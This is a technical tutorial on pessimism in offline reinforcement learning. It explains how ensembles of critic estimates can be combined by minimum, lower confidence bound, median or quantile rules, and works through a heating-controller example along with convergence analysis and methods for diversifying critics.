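# Combining an ensemble of value estimates for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: minimum, lower confidence bound, median and other rules

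## Why offline learning needs pessimistic values, and what an ensemble provides

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards, usually by trying things out. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program cannot experiment and must learn only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. This matters wherever experiments are expensive or dangerous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm that has inherited ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule.

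An offline learning program must estimate the value of actions that don't appear in its data. It will overrate some of them and then choose those. One common remedy is to train several value estimates and combine them into a single cautious one, such as their minimum, their average minus a multiple of their spread, or their median.

### The parts of the problem

As an example, suppose a program runs the heating in an office building. The state s is what the program can observe, such as the indoor and outdoor temperature and the time of day. The action a is the heater's power, from 0 to 100%. Every 15 minutes the program receives a reward r, equal to points for comfort minus the cost of the energy. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below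 1, for instance 0.99.

The dataset consists of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state. Suppose the building's old controller produced the dataset over one winter and never ran the heater above 40%.

A critic is a learned function Q(s,a), nowadays almost always a neural network, that estimates the return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The log does not contain the right answers, because the new policy has never run the building. So training makes a substitute out of the critic's own estimates, the temporal-difference target or TD target:

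y = r + γ Q′(s′, a′), where a′ = π(s′)

If the reward is 0.2 and the estimate for the next state and action is 10, the target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1, and training moves Q(s,a) towards 10.1. Q′ is the target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic. Without it, the target would shift with every training step.

With only a few possible actions, the policy can take the one with the highest Q. Heater power is continuous, so a second network, the actor, represents the policy. The actor-critic training loop alternates between moving the critic towards its targets and moving the actor towards actions with high critic values. In each target, r and s′ come from the log, but the next action a′ comes from the current policy, and the loop doesn't require it to resemble any action in the log.

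### How overestimation arises

On a cold morning, the log has plenty of records for 40% power but none for 60, 80 or 100%. The critic correctly values 40% power at 10.3. Suppose the other three actions each have a true value of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is off by a random error between −1 and +1. The errors might be +0.7, −0.1 and −0.6, which gives estimates of 10.7, 9.9 and 9.4. These errors average to zero, but the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it picks 60% power, whose estimated value is 10.7.

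*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that in this set-up, when m actions have equal true value, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is 0.5 for three actions and about 0.82 for ten. In the heating example, at least one of the three unseen actions gets a higher estimate than the well-known 40% in about 73% of draws, although all three are worse.

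The highest estimate can be too high even without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that if the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average across the actions, but have a mean squared error C above zero, then the highest must exceed the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever causes the errors. In one illustration, they fitted polynomials to exact samples of the true values of ten actions, and the maximum of the fitted values was still too high almost everywhere. A more flexible curve that passed through every sample did worse between the samples, which is a concern for neural networks because they are very flexible.

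The inflated 10.7 then enters a TD target. Whatever state and action came before the cold morning now looks better than it is, and so does whatever came before that. If every step added a fresh average surplus of 0.5, the total would settle at 0.99 × 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 49.5, on values that ought to be around 10. Real errors are not this regular, but Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, derive the same kind of build-up in general:

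ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

Here ζₖ is the critic's total error after k rounds, δₖ is the error in fitting the latest targets, and E averages over next states. Training never directly reduces δₖ on state-action pairs missing from the data, so δₖ is likely to be large there.

An agent that can still act in its environment can correct an estimate that is too high. If it tries 60% power and the office overheats, the reward is poor and the estimate comes down. Too much optimism may even help such an agent, because it leads to exploration. An offline agent can't collect the data that would correct its estimate. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic values for state-action pairs that are missing from the data. They list three causes. The dataset may lack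 data near the chosen action. The sampled next states may misrepresent the true transition probabilities. Training also weights errors by how often each pair occurs in the dataset, which may have little to do with how often the new policy would encounter it.

Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm. In the most telling experiment, two agents learned simultaneously with the same algorithm and from the same stream of data, but only one controlled the robot. The other agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the controlling agent stayed stable. The problem persisted with a large, deliberately varied dataset and with a dataset from an expert. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, on expert data from a running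 robot. The actual returns were negative, while the critic's values were enormous and positive. More expert data did not fix this, so ordinary overfitting seems an unlikely explanation. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the algorithms with the strongest scores also had stable value estimates.

### The pessimism principle

Offline learning needs caution even when actions have no later consequences. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 on average and the second pays 0, both with random noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset has one record of the second machine, and all the others are of the first. Picking the machine with the higher average in the data is wrong at least 7.5% of the time, however many records of the first machine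 there are, because the single record of the second is sometimes high by chance.

Pessimism means ranking options by an estimate that is probably too low, subtracting more where there is less data. For the slot machines, Chen and colleagues subtract an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, and with high probability the lucky machine is then no longer chosen.

Why should this give good policies, and not merely timid ones? Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, set out the standard argument. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and L(π) a lower estimate, so that L(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy. Let π* be the best policy and π the one with the highest L. Then the loss from using π splits into three terms:

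V(π*) − V(π) = [V(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π)] + [L(π) − V(π)]

The middle term is at most zero, because π has the highest L. The last is also at most zero, because L never exceeds V. What remains is

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*)

So the loss is at most the amount by which L undervalues the best policy. The guarantee doesn't depend on how much L undervalues poor policies.

The same line also shows the problem with excessive caution, or over-conservatism. An estimate of minus one million for every policy is a valid lower bound, but it is useless for choosing between policies. Suppose instead that 60% power in the heating example has a true value of 12 and a cautious estimate of 9. The bound holds, but the program stays with 40% power at 10.3, and the building loses 1.7 points. A method has to keep L below the true value and, at least for good policies, close to it. Aggregation rules differ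 mainly in how they balance these two requirements.

Pessimism can't make up for missing data. The guarantee in Chen and colleagues depends on how well the dataset covers the best option. This is a much weaker requirement than covering every option, but a dataset can still fail to meet it. Rawat reports a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data if the data leave out what the best policy does.

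### What several critics add

Counting records works for two slot machines but not for a building, where the exact same temperatures hardly ever recur. A method then needs some other sign that the data contain little information about a given state and action, and an ensemble provides one.

An ensemble is a set of N critics that learn the same task from the same data, usually starting from different random weights. Training moves all their estimates towards the targets for the logged actions, so the estimates end up close together at 40% power. At 80%, there are no such targets, and each critic's estimate depends on how its network extrapolates, much as several smooth curves can pass through the same points and separate beyond the last one. The spread of the estimates, or disagreement, is therefore small where there are data and tends to grow away from them.

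An, Moon and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), using ten critics and data from a simulated running robot. The critics' estimates had a higher standard deviation on random actions than on actions from the policy that had collected the data. This supports the basic idea, but the test is fairly easy because a random action usually lies far from the data. Actions just outside the data are harder to detect, and a policy that improves step by step will reach those first.

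Disagreement among the critics is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and which more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment itself. For example, on a day with unpredictable sunshine, 40% power may give a pleasant office or a stuffy one. Each critic estimates the average return, so with enough such days in the log, all N critics can agree on that average however much single days differ. A cautious rule based on their disagreement would then subtract very little, which is right if the aim is a high average return, but avoiding bad days requires a different method.

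However, disagreement is only a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example of the slot machine with a single lucky record, ten flexible networks trained on that record can all reproduce it, so they agree with each other and are all wrong. When critics are trained on identical data, their disagreement mostly indicates where they have to extrapolate. It may indicate much less about how noisy the few available records are.

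The running-robot data come from D4RL, the standard collection of offline datasets. Its most used part covers three simulated robots, halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, with six datasets for each. "Random" comes from a random policy and "expert" from a fully trained one. "Medium" comes from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and "medium-expert" mixes the two. "Medium-replay" and "full-replay" hold the experience an agent gathered while training up to medium or expert level. Researchers train on a dataset, run the finished policy in the simulator, and rescale its average return so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. A policy can score above 100. The score measures how well the policy acts, but not whether the critics' values were accurate. Computing it also requires a simulator, which the hospital and the firm with the old logs would not have.

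### Other ways to be cautious

Ensembles are one of several approaches, and many methods combine them. Another approach keeps the policy close to the actions in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data and lets the policy choose among them, with small adjustments. Kumar and colleagues object that staying close to the old controller's behavior is too strict, because if that controller acted almost at random, the new policy will too, even when the data would support a much better one. Their method only requires the policy to avoid actions that the old controller hardly ever took.

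Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead changes the critic's training loss, adding a term that pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the dataset. A third approach avoids using the critic's values for unseen actions at all. The simplest version, which Fujimoto and colleagues analyse for small problems, takes the maximum in the TD target only over actions that the dataset contains for the next state.

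An and colleagues argue that such methods hold the policy back from unseen actions whether those actions are good or bad. An ensemble can in principle be more selective. If all the critics agree that 45% power would be slightly better than 40%, the deduction is small and the policy can move there. This selectivity is the main attraction of using an ensemble, and it depends entirely on the critics' disagreement being informative.

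### From double Q-learning to the two-critic minimum

The second critic predates offline deep learning and was introduced to correct the bias that comes from taking a maximum. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt linked that bias to the winner's curse in auctions and demonstrated it on roulette. Each one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average, yet after 100,000 rounds of updates ordinary Q-learning could still value every bet at more than $20. Double Q-learning trains two value functions on separate data and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it, which removes the overestimation but can produce underestimates. In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the method to deep networks by using the existing target network as the second function. The two networks are nearly identical, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and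 Machado (2025) trained two functions, as the original method does, and outperformed the target-network version on 47 of 57 Atari games. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) found in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that the target-network version hardly helped in actor-critic methods. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the TD target. They accepted that this may underestimate values, because a policy avoids undervalued actions and so does not spread the error as it would an overestimate. They also noticed that the minimum falls further below the average when the estimates are more uncertain, so it favours actions with reliable estimates. Later that year, the BCQ paper by Fujimoto and colleagues used the minimum deliberately to penalise uncertainty about future states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*,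 a 2025 thesis, still builds on TD3.

In the heating example, suppose the true values of the three unseen actions are still 10 and each critic has its own independent errors between −1 and +1. Ranking the actions by the lower of two critics' estimates reduces the average surplus of the highest-ranked unseen action from 0.5 to about 0.09, and an unseen action ranks above the better 40% setting in about 32% of draws instead of 73%. With three critics, the surplus becomes a deficit of about 0.16, and the wrong choice happens in about 12% of draws. These improvements depend on the errors being independent. If all the critics make the same errors, their lowest estimate is the same as a single critic's, however many critics there are, and the surplus stays at 0.5.

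## What each rule computes and what it assumes about uncertainty

An aggregation rule is a statistic, such as the minimum, that combines N critic estimates for the same state and action into one number. There are few distinct ways to combine two estimates, but with five or more critics, the choice of rule can determine which action the policy takes.

### Five rules applied to the same estimates

Let Q₁, …, Q_N be the estimates. The mean m is their sum divided by N. The median is the middle estimate once they are in order, or the average of the two middle ones if N is even. A quantile rule takes the estimate at some other position in the order, so the median is the 50% quantile and the minimum is the 0% quantile. The lower confidence bound (LCB) is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

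LCB = m − βs, where s = √( (1/N) Σ (Qᵢ − m)² )

The standard deviation s measures the critics' disagreement, and β, which is zero or more, sets how much of it to subtract.

Programs differ in how they compute s and the quantiles. Some divide by N − 1 instead of N inside the square root, which makes s about 41% larger for two critics and 5% larger for ten, so the same β gives a more pessimistic estimate. Quantiles in small ensembles depend on the convention used. With five critics, a common convention makes the second-lowest estimate the 25% quantile and interpolates for percentages that fall between two estimates. If the two lowest estimates are 4 and 12.5, the 10% quantile is 7.4 with interpolation and 4 without it.

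Suppose that five critics score four possible heater settings on the same cold morning:

- A: 10.2, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 9.8
- B: 18, 14, 12, 11, 5
- C: 13, 13, 12.5, 12.5, 4
- D: 30, 11, 11, 11, 11

The rules give these values, with the highest in each column in bold:

| Action | Mean | Median | Second-lowest | Minimum | LCB, β = 1 | LCB, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 | **9.86** | **9.72** |
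| B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 7.76 | 3.51 |
| C | 11.0 | **12.5** | **12.5** | 4.0 | 7.49 | 3.99 |
| D | **14.8** | 11.0 | 11.0 | **11.0** | 7.20 | −0.40 |

The mean ranks D first because a single critic estimates its value at 30. If that critic had estimated 11 like the others, D's mean would be 11 and B would rank first. The minimum also ranks D first, but the estimate of 30 doesn't affect it. D's lowest estimate is 11, and every other action has at least one estimate below 10.

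The median and the second-lowest estimate both favour C, since neither depends on how low C's worst estimate is. Four of the critics' estimates for C are 12.5 or more, and the fifth could be 4 or −400 without changing either number. The LCB chooses A, which has the lowest mean of the four but a standard deviation of only 0.14, compared with 4.2, 3.5 and 7.6 for B, C and D. As β rises from zero, the LCB's choice switches directly from D to A at about 0.64, and it never chooses B or C.

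The best choice depends on why the odd estimates differ from the rest, which we can't tell from the five numbers alone. If C's estimate of 4 comes from an unlucky set of starting weights, 12.5 is probably close to the truth and the minimum rejects a good action. If only that critic extrapolated correctly from mornings when the office overheated, using the median is dangerous.

### What the disagreement is supposed to represent

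An aggregation rule has a probabilistic meaning only under some model of how the estimates relate to the true value. Two models are common, and they lead to quite different interpretations of the same rule.

In one model, each critic's estimate equals the true value plus an independent error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The minimum of five estimates is then too high only if all five are, which happens with probability 1/32. But adding critics also makes the mean accurate, so a large ensemble would hardly need pessimism.

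In the other model, the critics are samples from a range of plausible value functions, and the true value function is like one more sample. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) take this view in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* and treat s as an estimate of the standard deviation of a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs after seeing the data. If the five critics and the true value are ranked together, the true value is equally likely to hold any of the six places, so it has a 1/6 chance of lying below all five critics.

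For five critics and normal distributions, the chance that each rule's number exceeds the true value is as follows:

| Rule | Critics scatter independently around the truth | Truth is like one more critic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median | 50% | 50% |
| Second-lowest | 19% | 33% |
| Minimum | 3% | 17% |
| LCB, β = 1 | 6% | 23% |
| LCB, β = 2 | 0.8% | 9% |

The second model seems closer to offline learning. Critics with the same design and the same data extrapolate to an unseen action in similar ways, so averaging fifty of them doesn't show what the building would do at 80% power. Even the second model may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the true value lies within the range such networks tend to produce. Both columns also describe an action chosen in advance, and the risk is greater for an action chosen because it has the highest aggregated value.

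Bai and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using the standard deviation in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. They show that, for a suitable β, βs estimates the penalty used in proofs of good offline performance. That penalty shrinks as the data contain more similar state-action pairs. With neural networks, the standard deviation did not automatically behave this way, and the method needed extra training on unseen actions.

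If the true value is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, β determines the chance that it lies below the bound m − βs. That chance is about 16% for β = 1 and about 2% for β = 2. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the chances could be as high as 50% and 20%. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) chose a normal distribution for computational efficiency and fitted it to two critics, whose estimates determine a mean and a standard deviation but give no information about the distribution's shape.

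### The minimum as an approximate lower confidence bound

The normal distribution also connects the minimum to the LCB. Suppose that N estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An and colleagues use this approximation for their expected minimum:

E[minimum] ≈ μ − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) σ

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The formula comes from the idea that N draws divide the probability into N + 1 parts of equal average size, so the lowest draw should lie near the 1/(N + 1) quantile. For ten draws, that quantile is 1.34 standard deviations below the mean. The average minimum is lower because occasional very low draws pull it down, and the terms with π correct for this. An and colleagues credit the formula to Royston, while *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* traces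 the constant π/8 to Elfving in 1947.

The approximation gives 0.60 standard deviations for two critics, 1.56 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.03 for five hundred. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists the average distance between the highest and lowest draw. By symmetry, half of that is the average distance from the mean to the minimum, so the exact values are 0.564, 1.539 and 2.249 for two, ten and fifty draws. The approximation is therefore about 6% too high for two critics and almost exact for fifty. Blom's 1958 version, which uses 3/8 in place of π/8, is slightly more accurate for small ensembles. For ten draws, RDocumentation's *evNormOrdStats* lists 1.547 from Blom's version and an exact value of 1.539.

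A larger ensemble makes the minimum more pessimistic even when the distribution of estimates stays the same. The mean, the standard deviation and any fixed quantile between 0 and 100% converge as N grows. With the minimum, N determines the degree of caution, whereas the LCB lets a designer choose the two separately. Going from ten critics to five hundred roughly doubles how far the minimum falls below the mean, but requires fifty times as many networks.

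The σ in the formula is the standard deviation of the distribution that produces the critics, but the LCB uses s, the standard deviation of the critics actually trained. In small ensembles, s underestimates σ on average. For ten normal draws it averages 0.92σ, so the β that gives the LCB the same average as the minimum is 1.67, not 1.54. For fifty critics, that β is 2.28. Even with the same average, the two rules differ from one action to the next. With ten independent normal critics, the minimum has a standard deviation of about 0.59σ and the matching LCB about 0.48σ, because the LCB uses all ten estimates and the minimum only one.

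An and colleagues also checked the connection in an experiment with ten real critics on the simulated running robot. The distance from the mean to the minimum was highly correlated with the standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same normal approximation to justify taking the minimum.

The approximation does not hold when the estimates are skewed. The next table shows the average distance from the mean to the minimum, in standard deviations, for the normal distribution and two exponential distributions, one with a long tail of high estimates and one with a long tail of low estimates. The last column is the greatest average distance possible for N independent draws from any one distribution, (N − 1)/√(2N − 1). *Maxmin Q-Learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound.

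| N | Approximation | Exact normal | Long upper tail | Long lower tail | Greatest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 3.50 | 4.92 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 3.04 | 1.00 | 5.79 | 15.79 |

With two critics, the shape of the distribution of estimates hardly affects how much the minimum subtracts from the mean. With fifty, the minimum subtracts more than three times as much for a long lower tail as for a long upper tail, although the standard deviations are equal. Action D is an extreme case of a long upper tail, and its minimum is only half a standard deviation below its mean, compared with almost two standard deviations for action C. The LCB subtracts the same multiple of the standard deviation for both actions.

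Correlated critics cause a different problem. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses a standard way to write normal variables that all have the same correlation ρ with each other. In terms of critics it is

Qᵢ = μ + σ( √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ )

where Z is an error that all the critics share, Zᵢ is critic i's own error, and all of these errors are independent standard normal variables. The shared error moves every estimate by the same amount, so only the individual errors separate the minimum from the mean. The expected distance shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.9, it falls from 1.54σ to 0.49σ for ten critics and from 3.04σ to 0.96σ for five hundred. Four independent critics would subtract more than those five hundred.

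Correlation shrinks s by the same factor, on average. The minimum of ten equally correlated critics therefore still lies about 1.67 times s below their mean, and a plot of one against the other would reveal no problem. Neither the minimum nor the lower confidence bound accounts for the error that the critics share. If μ is the true value and ρ is 0.9, the lowest of ten critics is still too high about 31% of the time, compared with about once in a thousand for independent critics. A larger β can compensate only if the shared error is large where the critics disagree most.

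### Exact limits on the distance from mean to minimum

Some relations between the minimum and the LCB need no assumption about probability. With two critics, each estimate is |Q₁ − Q₂|/2 away from the mean, so s equals |Q₁ − Q₂|/2 as well. Hence

m − s = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2 = min(Q₁, Q₂)

The two-critic minimum is exactly the LCB with β = 1. Ciosek and colleagues use this identity to interpret the minimum in TD3 and SAC as an approximate confidence bound. The identity is consistent with the figure of 0.564σ above, because the s of two normal draws averages 0.564σ.

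The identity holds only when the variance is computed by dividing by N. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) divides by N − 1, so the multiplier that reproduces the minimum is 1/√2. With estimates of 8 and 12, the standard deviation is then 2.83, and β = 1 gives 7.17, which is more pessimistic than the minimum of 8.

For more than two critics, let d be the distance from the mean to the lowest estimate. The other N − 1 estimates must together lie d above the mean, since all deviations sum to zero. Their squared deviations are smallest if they share d equally, and then add up to d²/(N − 1). Therefore

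Ns² ≥ d² + d²/(N − 1) = d² N/(N − 1), and so d ≤ √(N − 1) s

The minimum is never more than √(N − 1) standard deviations below the mean. This limit is 1 for two critics, 2 for five, 3 for ten and 7 for fifty. If β exceeds this limit, the LCB is lower than every critic's estimate whenever the critics disagree.

A similar argument gives a limit in the other direction. For a given d, the spread is largest when a single critic accounts for all the surplus and the others all equal the minimum, as in action D. In that case d = s/√(N − 1), so for any set of estimates

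s/√(N − 1) ≤ m − minimum ≤ √(N − 1) s

With ten critics, the distance must be between a third of s and three times s, so some of the correlation that An and colleagues observed follows from these bounds.

An LCB below every critic's estimate can be reasonable. If the critics share most of their errors, the true value may well lie outside their range, and a large β is one crude way to allow for that. Ciosek and colleagues, whose agent could still explore, tuned the multiplier in their policy update to 3.65 in one setting and 2.54 in another, both far above the limit of 1 for two critics. But such an LCB extrapolates beyond what any critic has estimated, and the size of the deduction depends entirely on the assumption that uncertainty is proportional to s.

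### Outlying critics, and how a higher estimate can lower the LCB

The LCB with β = 1 chooses action A even though every critic gives action D a higher value. D's lowest estimate is 11, and A's highest is 10.2.

The reason is that the LCB can fall when one of its inputs rises. If critic i's estimate goes up by a small amount, the LCB changes by that amount times

(1/N) (1 − β(Qᵢ − m)/s)

This factor is negative if the critic is more than s/β above the mean. For D with β = 1, the highest critic is two standard deviations above the mean, so its factor is −0.2. If its estimate rises from 30 to 31, the LCB drops from 7.2 to 7.0. By the same reasoning as for the lowest estimate, no critic can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations above the mean. The LCB therefore never falls when an estimate rises if β is at most 1/√(N − 1), which is 1 for two critics, 0.5 for five and 0.33 for ten. For any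 larger β, it falls for some sets of estimates. The mean, the minimum and every quantile never fall when an estimate rises.

The factor matters when the actor follows the gradient of the LCB. For D, the highest critic's factor is negative, so the actor moves against the direction that would raise that critic's estimate. The other four critics each have a factor of 0.3. With the minimum, only the lowest critic contributes to the gradient.

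The LCB penalises D because of one high estimate. This is reasonable if a surprising estimate in either direction is a sign of missing data, but hard to defend if one critic sometimes simply fails. If one network trained on the same data can produce an estimate of 30, another might produce −8, and a normal distribution with D's mean and standard deviation puts a 26% chance on a value below 10. However, the normal distribution describes these estimates badly, since four critics agree exactly and none gives a low estimate. If critics tend to err upwards on unseen actions, as the mechanism of overestimation suggests, the high estimate may well be an isolated error and 11 a good guess.

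The rules respond very differently to such a failure. If D's highest estimate rises from 30 to 300, the mean rises to 68.8 and the LCB with β = 1 falls to −46.8, while the median, the second-lowest estimate and the minimum remain at 11. If instead C's lowest estimate falls from 4 to −100, the mean falls to −9.8, the LCB to about −55 and the minimum to −100, while the median and the second-lowest estimate stay at 12.5.

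The minimum of five critics tolerates four that are much too high but none that are much too low, so it suits problems where the main danger is overestimation. The second-lowest estimate tolerates one low failure and up to three high ones. The median tolerates two in either direction, which is useful if corrupted data can throw some critics far off, but it is barely pessimistic. If the estimates are distributed symmetrically, the median averages the same as the mean, however much the critics disagree.

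### Whether repeated backups converge

These properties also affect training if the aggregated number enters the TD target. The effect is easiest to analyse in a problem with finitely many states and actions and a fixed policy π. Each critic is then a table with one entry for every state and action. A backup replaces every entry with its TD target, averaged over the possible next states:

Qᵢ(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) G(s′, π(s′))

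P(s′|s,a) is the probability of the next state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and G is the aggregated estimate at s′. All the critics share this target.

Suppose the corresponding entries of two ensembles differ by at most ε. If the aggregated values also differ by at most ε, the entries differ by at most γε after one backup, γ²ε after two, and so on. The backup is therefore a contraction with factor γ, so training approaches the same final values from any starting point.

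The mean satisfies this condition because the average of several changes can't exceed the largest change. The minimum and the quantiles satisfy it because they never fall when an estimate rises, and they rise by ε when every estimate rises by ε. Suppose corresponding estimates in two ensembles differ by at most ε. Adding ε to every estimate in either ensemble makes each at least as high as its counterpart in the other. The raised ensemble's aggregated value is then at least as high as the other's, so the original aggregated values differ by at most ε.

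The LCB can change by more. Its mean changes by at most ε and its standard deviation also by at most ε, so the LCB changes by at most (1 + β)ε. The guaranteed factor is only γ(1 + β), which is below 1 if

β < (1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.99, β would have to be below about 0.0101. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.11.

This condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and in several cases it is far too strict. The mean and the standard deviation can't both change by the full ε, because if every estimate moves by ε in the same direction, the standard deviation stays the same. If the mean changes by u, the standard deviation can change by at most √(ε² − u²). The LCB therefore changes by at most √(1 + β²) ε, which raises the limit on β for γ = 0.99 from 0.0101 to 0.14. If β is at most 1/√(N − 1), the argument for the minimum and quantiles also applies to the LCB, and the factor is γ. With two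 critics and β = 1, the LCB is the minimum and converges for any γ below 1, although β is about a hundred times the limit of 0.0101 that the simple condition gives for γ = 0.99.

When the critics are exact tables, even a large β causes no lasting problem, because a single backup with a shared target gives them all identical entries. This makes s zero everywhere and leaves ordinary policy evaluation. Lan and colleagues proved a related result for tabular Q-learning, where the policy improves along with the values. Their theorem covers any aggregation that changes by no more than its inputs do and gives the ordinary maximum over actions when the critics agree. They apply it to the mean and the minimum, showing that the critics converge to the true optimal values in both cases. However, the theorem requires unlimited updates of every state-action pair, and an offline dataset provides no updates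 for pairs it doesn't contain.

With neural networks, updates on logged actions also change the estimates for unseen ones, so disagreement can persist and grow with the values. Suppose that a state always leads back to itself, γ is 0.99, and the critics' standard deviation is always 5% of the absolute value of their mean. With β = 2, the lower confidence bound is the mean minus 10% of its absolute value. If the reward is 0.1 per step, the true value is 10, but the estimate settles far too low, at 0.1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.92. If the reward is −0.1, the true value is −10, but each backup multiplies the negative estimate by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 before adding the reward, so the estimate falls without limit.

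A rule that contracts in a table can still diverge when a network estimates the values. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) analyses very wide networks using a matrix C, which describes how strongly training on the logged pairs affects the estimates for the next states and the policy's actions there. If γ times the norm of C, a measure of its size, is 1 or more, repeated updates are liable to diverge. This can happen whether the critics have separate targets or a shared one, and the term responsible is present even without any pessimism. A small β therefore doesn't guarantee stable training in a network. Updates in a table can also be stable with a large β.

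## Building critics that disagree where data are missing

No aggregation rule can remove an error that all the critics share, so a designer has to build critics whose estimates agree on logged actions and differ more as actions get further from the logged ones.

### Different starting weights and different data

The usual method is to start each critic from different random weights. Bai and colleagues illustrated it with ten networks of identical design, trained on 60 points in a plane. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions rose smoothly with distance from the points. On walker2d, disagreement between their critics was lowest for logged actions, slightly higher for logged actions with a little random noise, and high for heavily disturbed or random ones. Including slightly noisy actions makes this a finer test than comparing only logged and random ones. However, the critics had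 also trained on unseen actions with artificial targets, so the random weights alone don't explain the result.

Adding critics to an ensemble doesn't always make their predictions more diverse. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, warn that the critics in a large ensemble may settle into a few groups, with similar predictions within each group.

A second way to make critics disagree is to train each one on a different sample of the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each transition a 50% chance of entering each critic's dataset. This helps with the slot machine that has a single lucky record. About five of ten critics train on that record, and the chance that all ten do is only 1 in 1,024. If there are n records of the same action with noise of standard deviation σ, the critics'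 averages differ by roughly σ/√n, the usual standard error. The drawback is that each critic learns from only about half of the data.

Resampling produces no disagreement if the data contain no variation. Osband and colleagues give the example of an environment where every observed reward is zero. Every resampled dataset then contains only zero rewards, and all the critics may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states absent from the data.

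### Fixed random prior networks

Their remedy is to add a random network pₖ to each critic and never train it:

Qₖ(s,a) = fₖ(s,a) + pₖ(s,a)

Training adjusts only fₖ, so that the sum matches the targets. Suppose the target for 40% power is 10. One critic's prior network gives 3 at 40% power and −2 at 80%, so its trainable part learns to output 7 at 40%. If it also outputs 7 at 80%, the critic's estimate there is 5. A second critic has prior values of −1 and 4, so its trainable part learns to output 11 at 40%. If it also outputs 11 at 80%, the critic's estimate there is 15. Both critics estimate 10 at 40% power, where there are data, but their estimates differ by 10 at 80%, where there are none.

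For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Let xᵢ be the features of record i, ỹᵢ its target with some added random noise, and θ̃ a random draw of weights from the prior distribution. The critic's weights are then

θ̃ + argmin over θ of [ Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢᵀ(θ̃ + θ))² + (σ²/λ)‖θ‖² ]

where σ² is the noise variance and λ the prior variance. If the data contain no information about some combination of features, the best correction θ is zero for that combination, and each critic keeps its own random prior there. In the simplest case there is one weight, every record has x = 1, σ² is 1 and λ is 4. The standard deviation between critics is then 2 without data, 0.89 after one record and 0.10 after a hundred.

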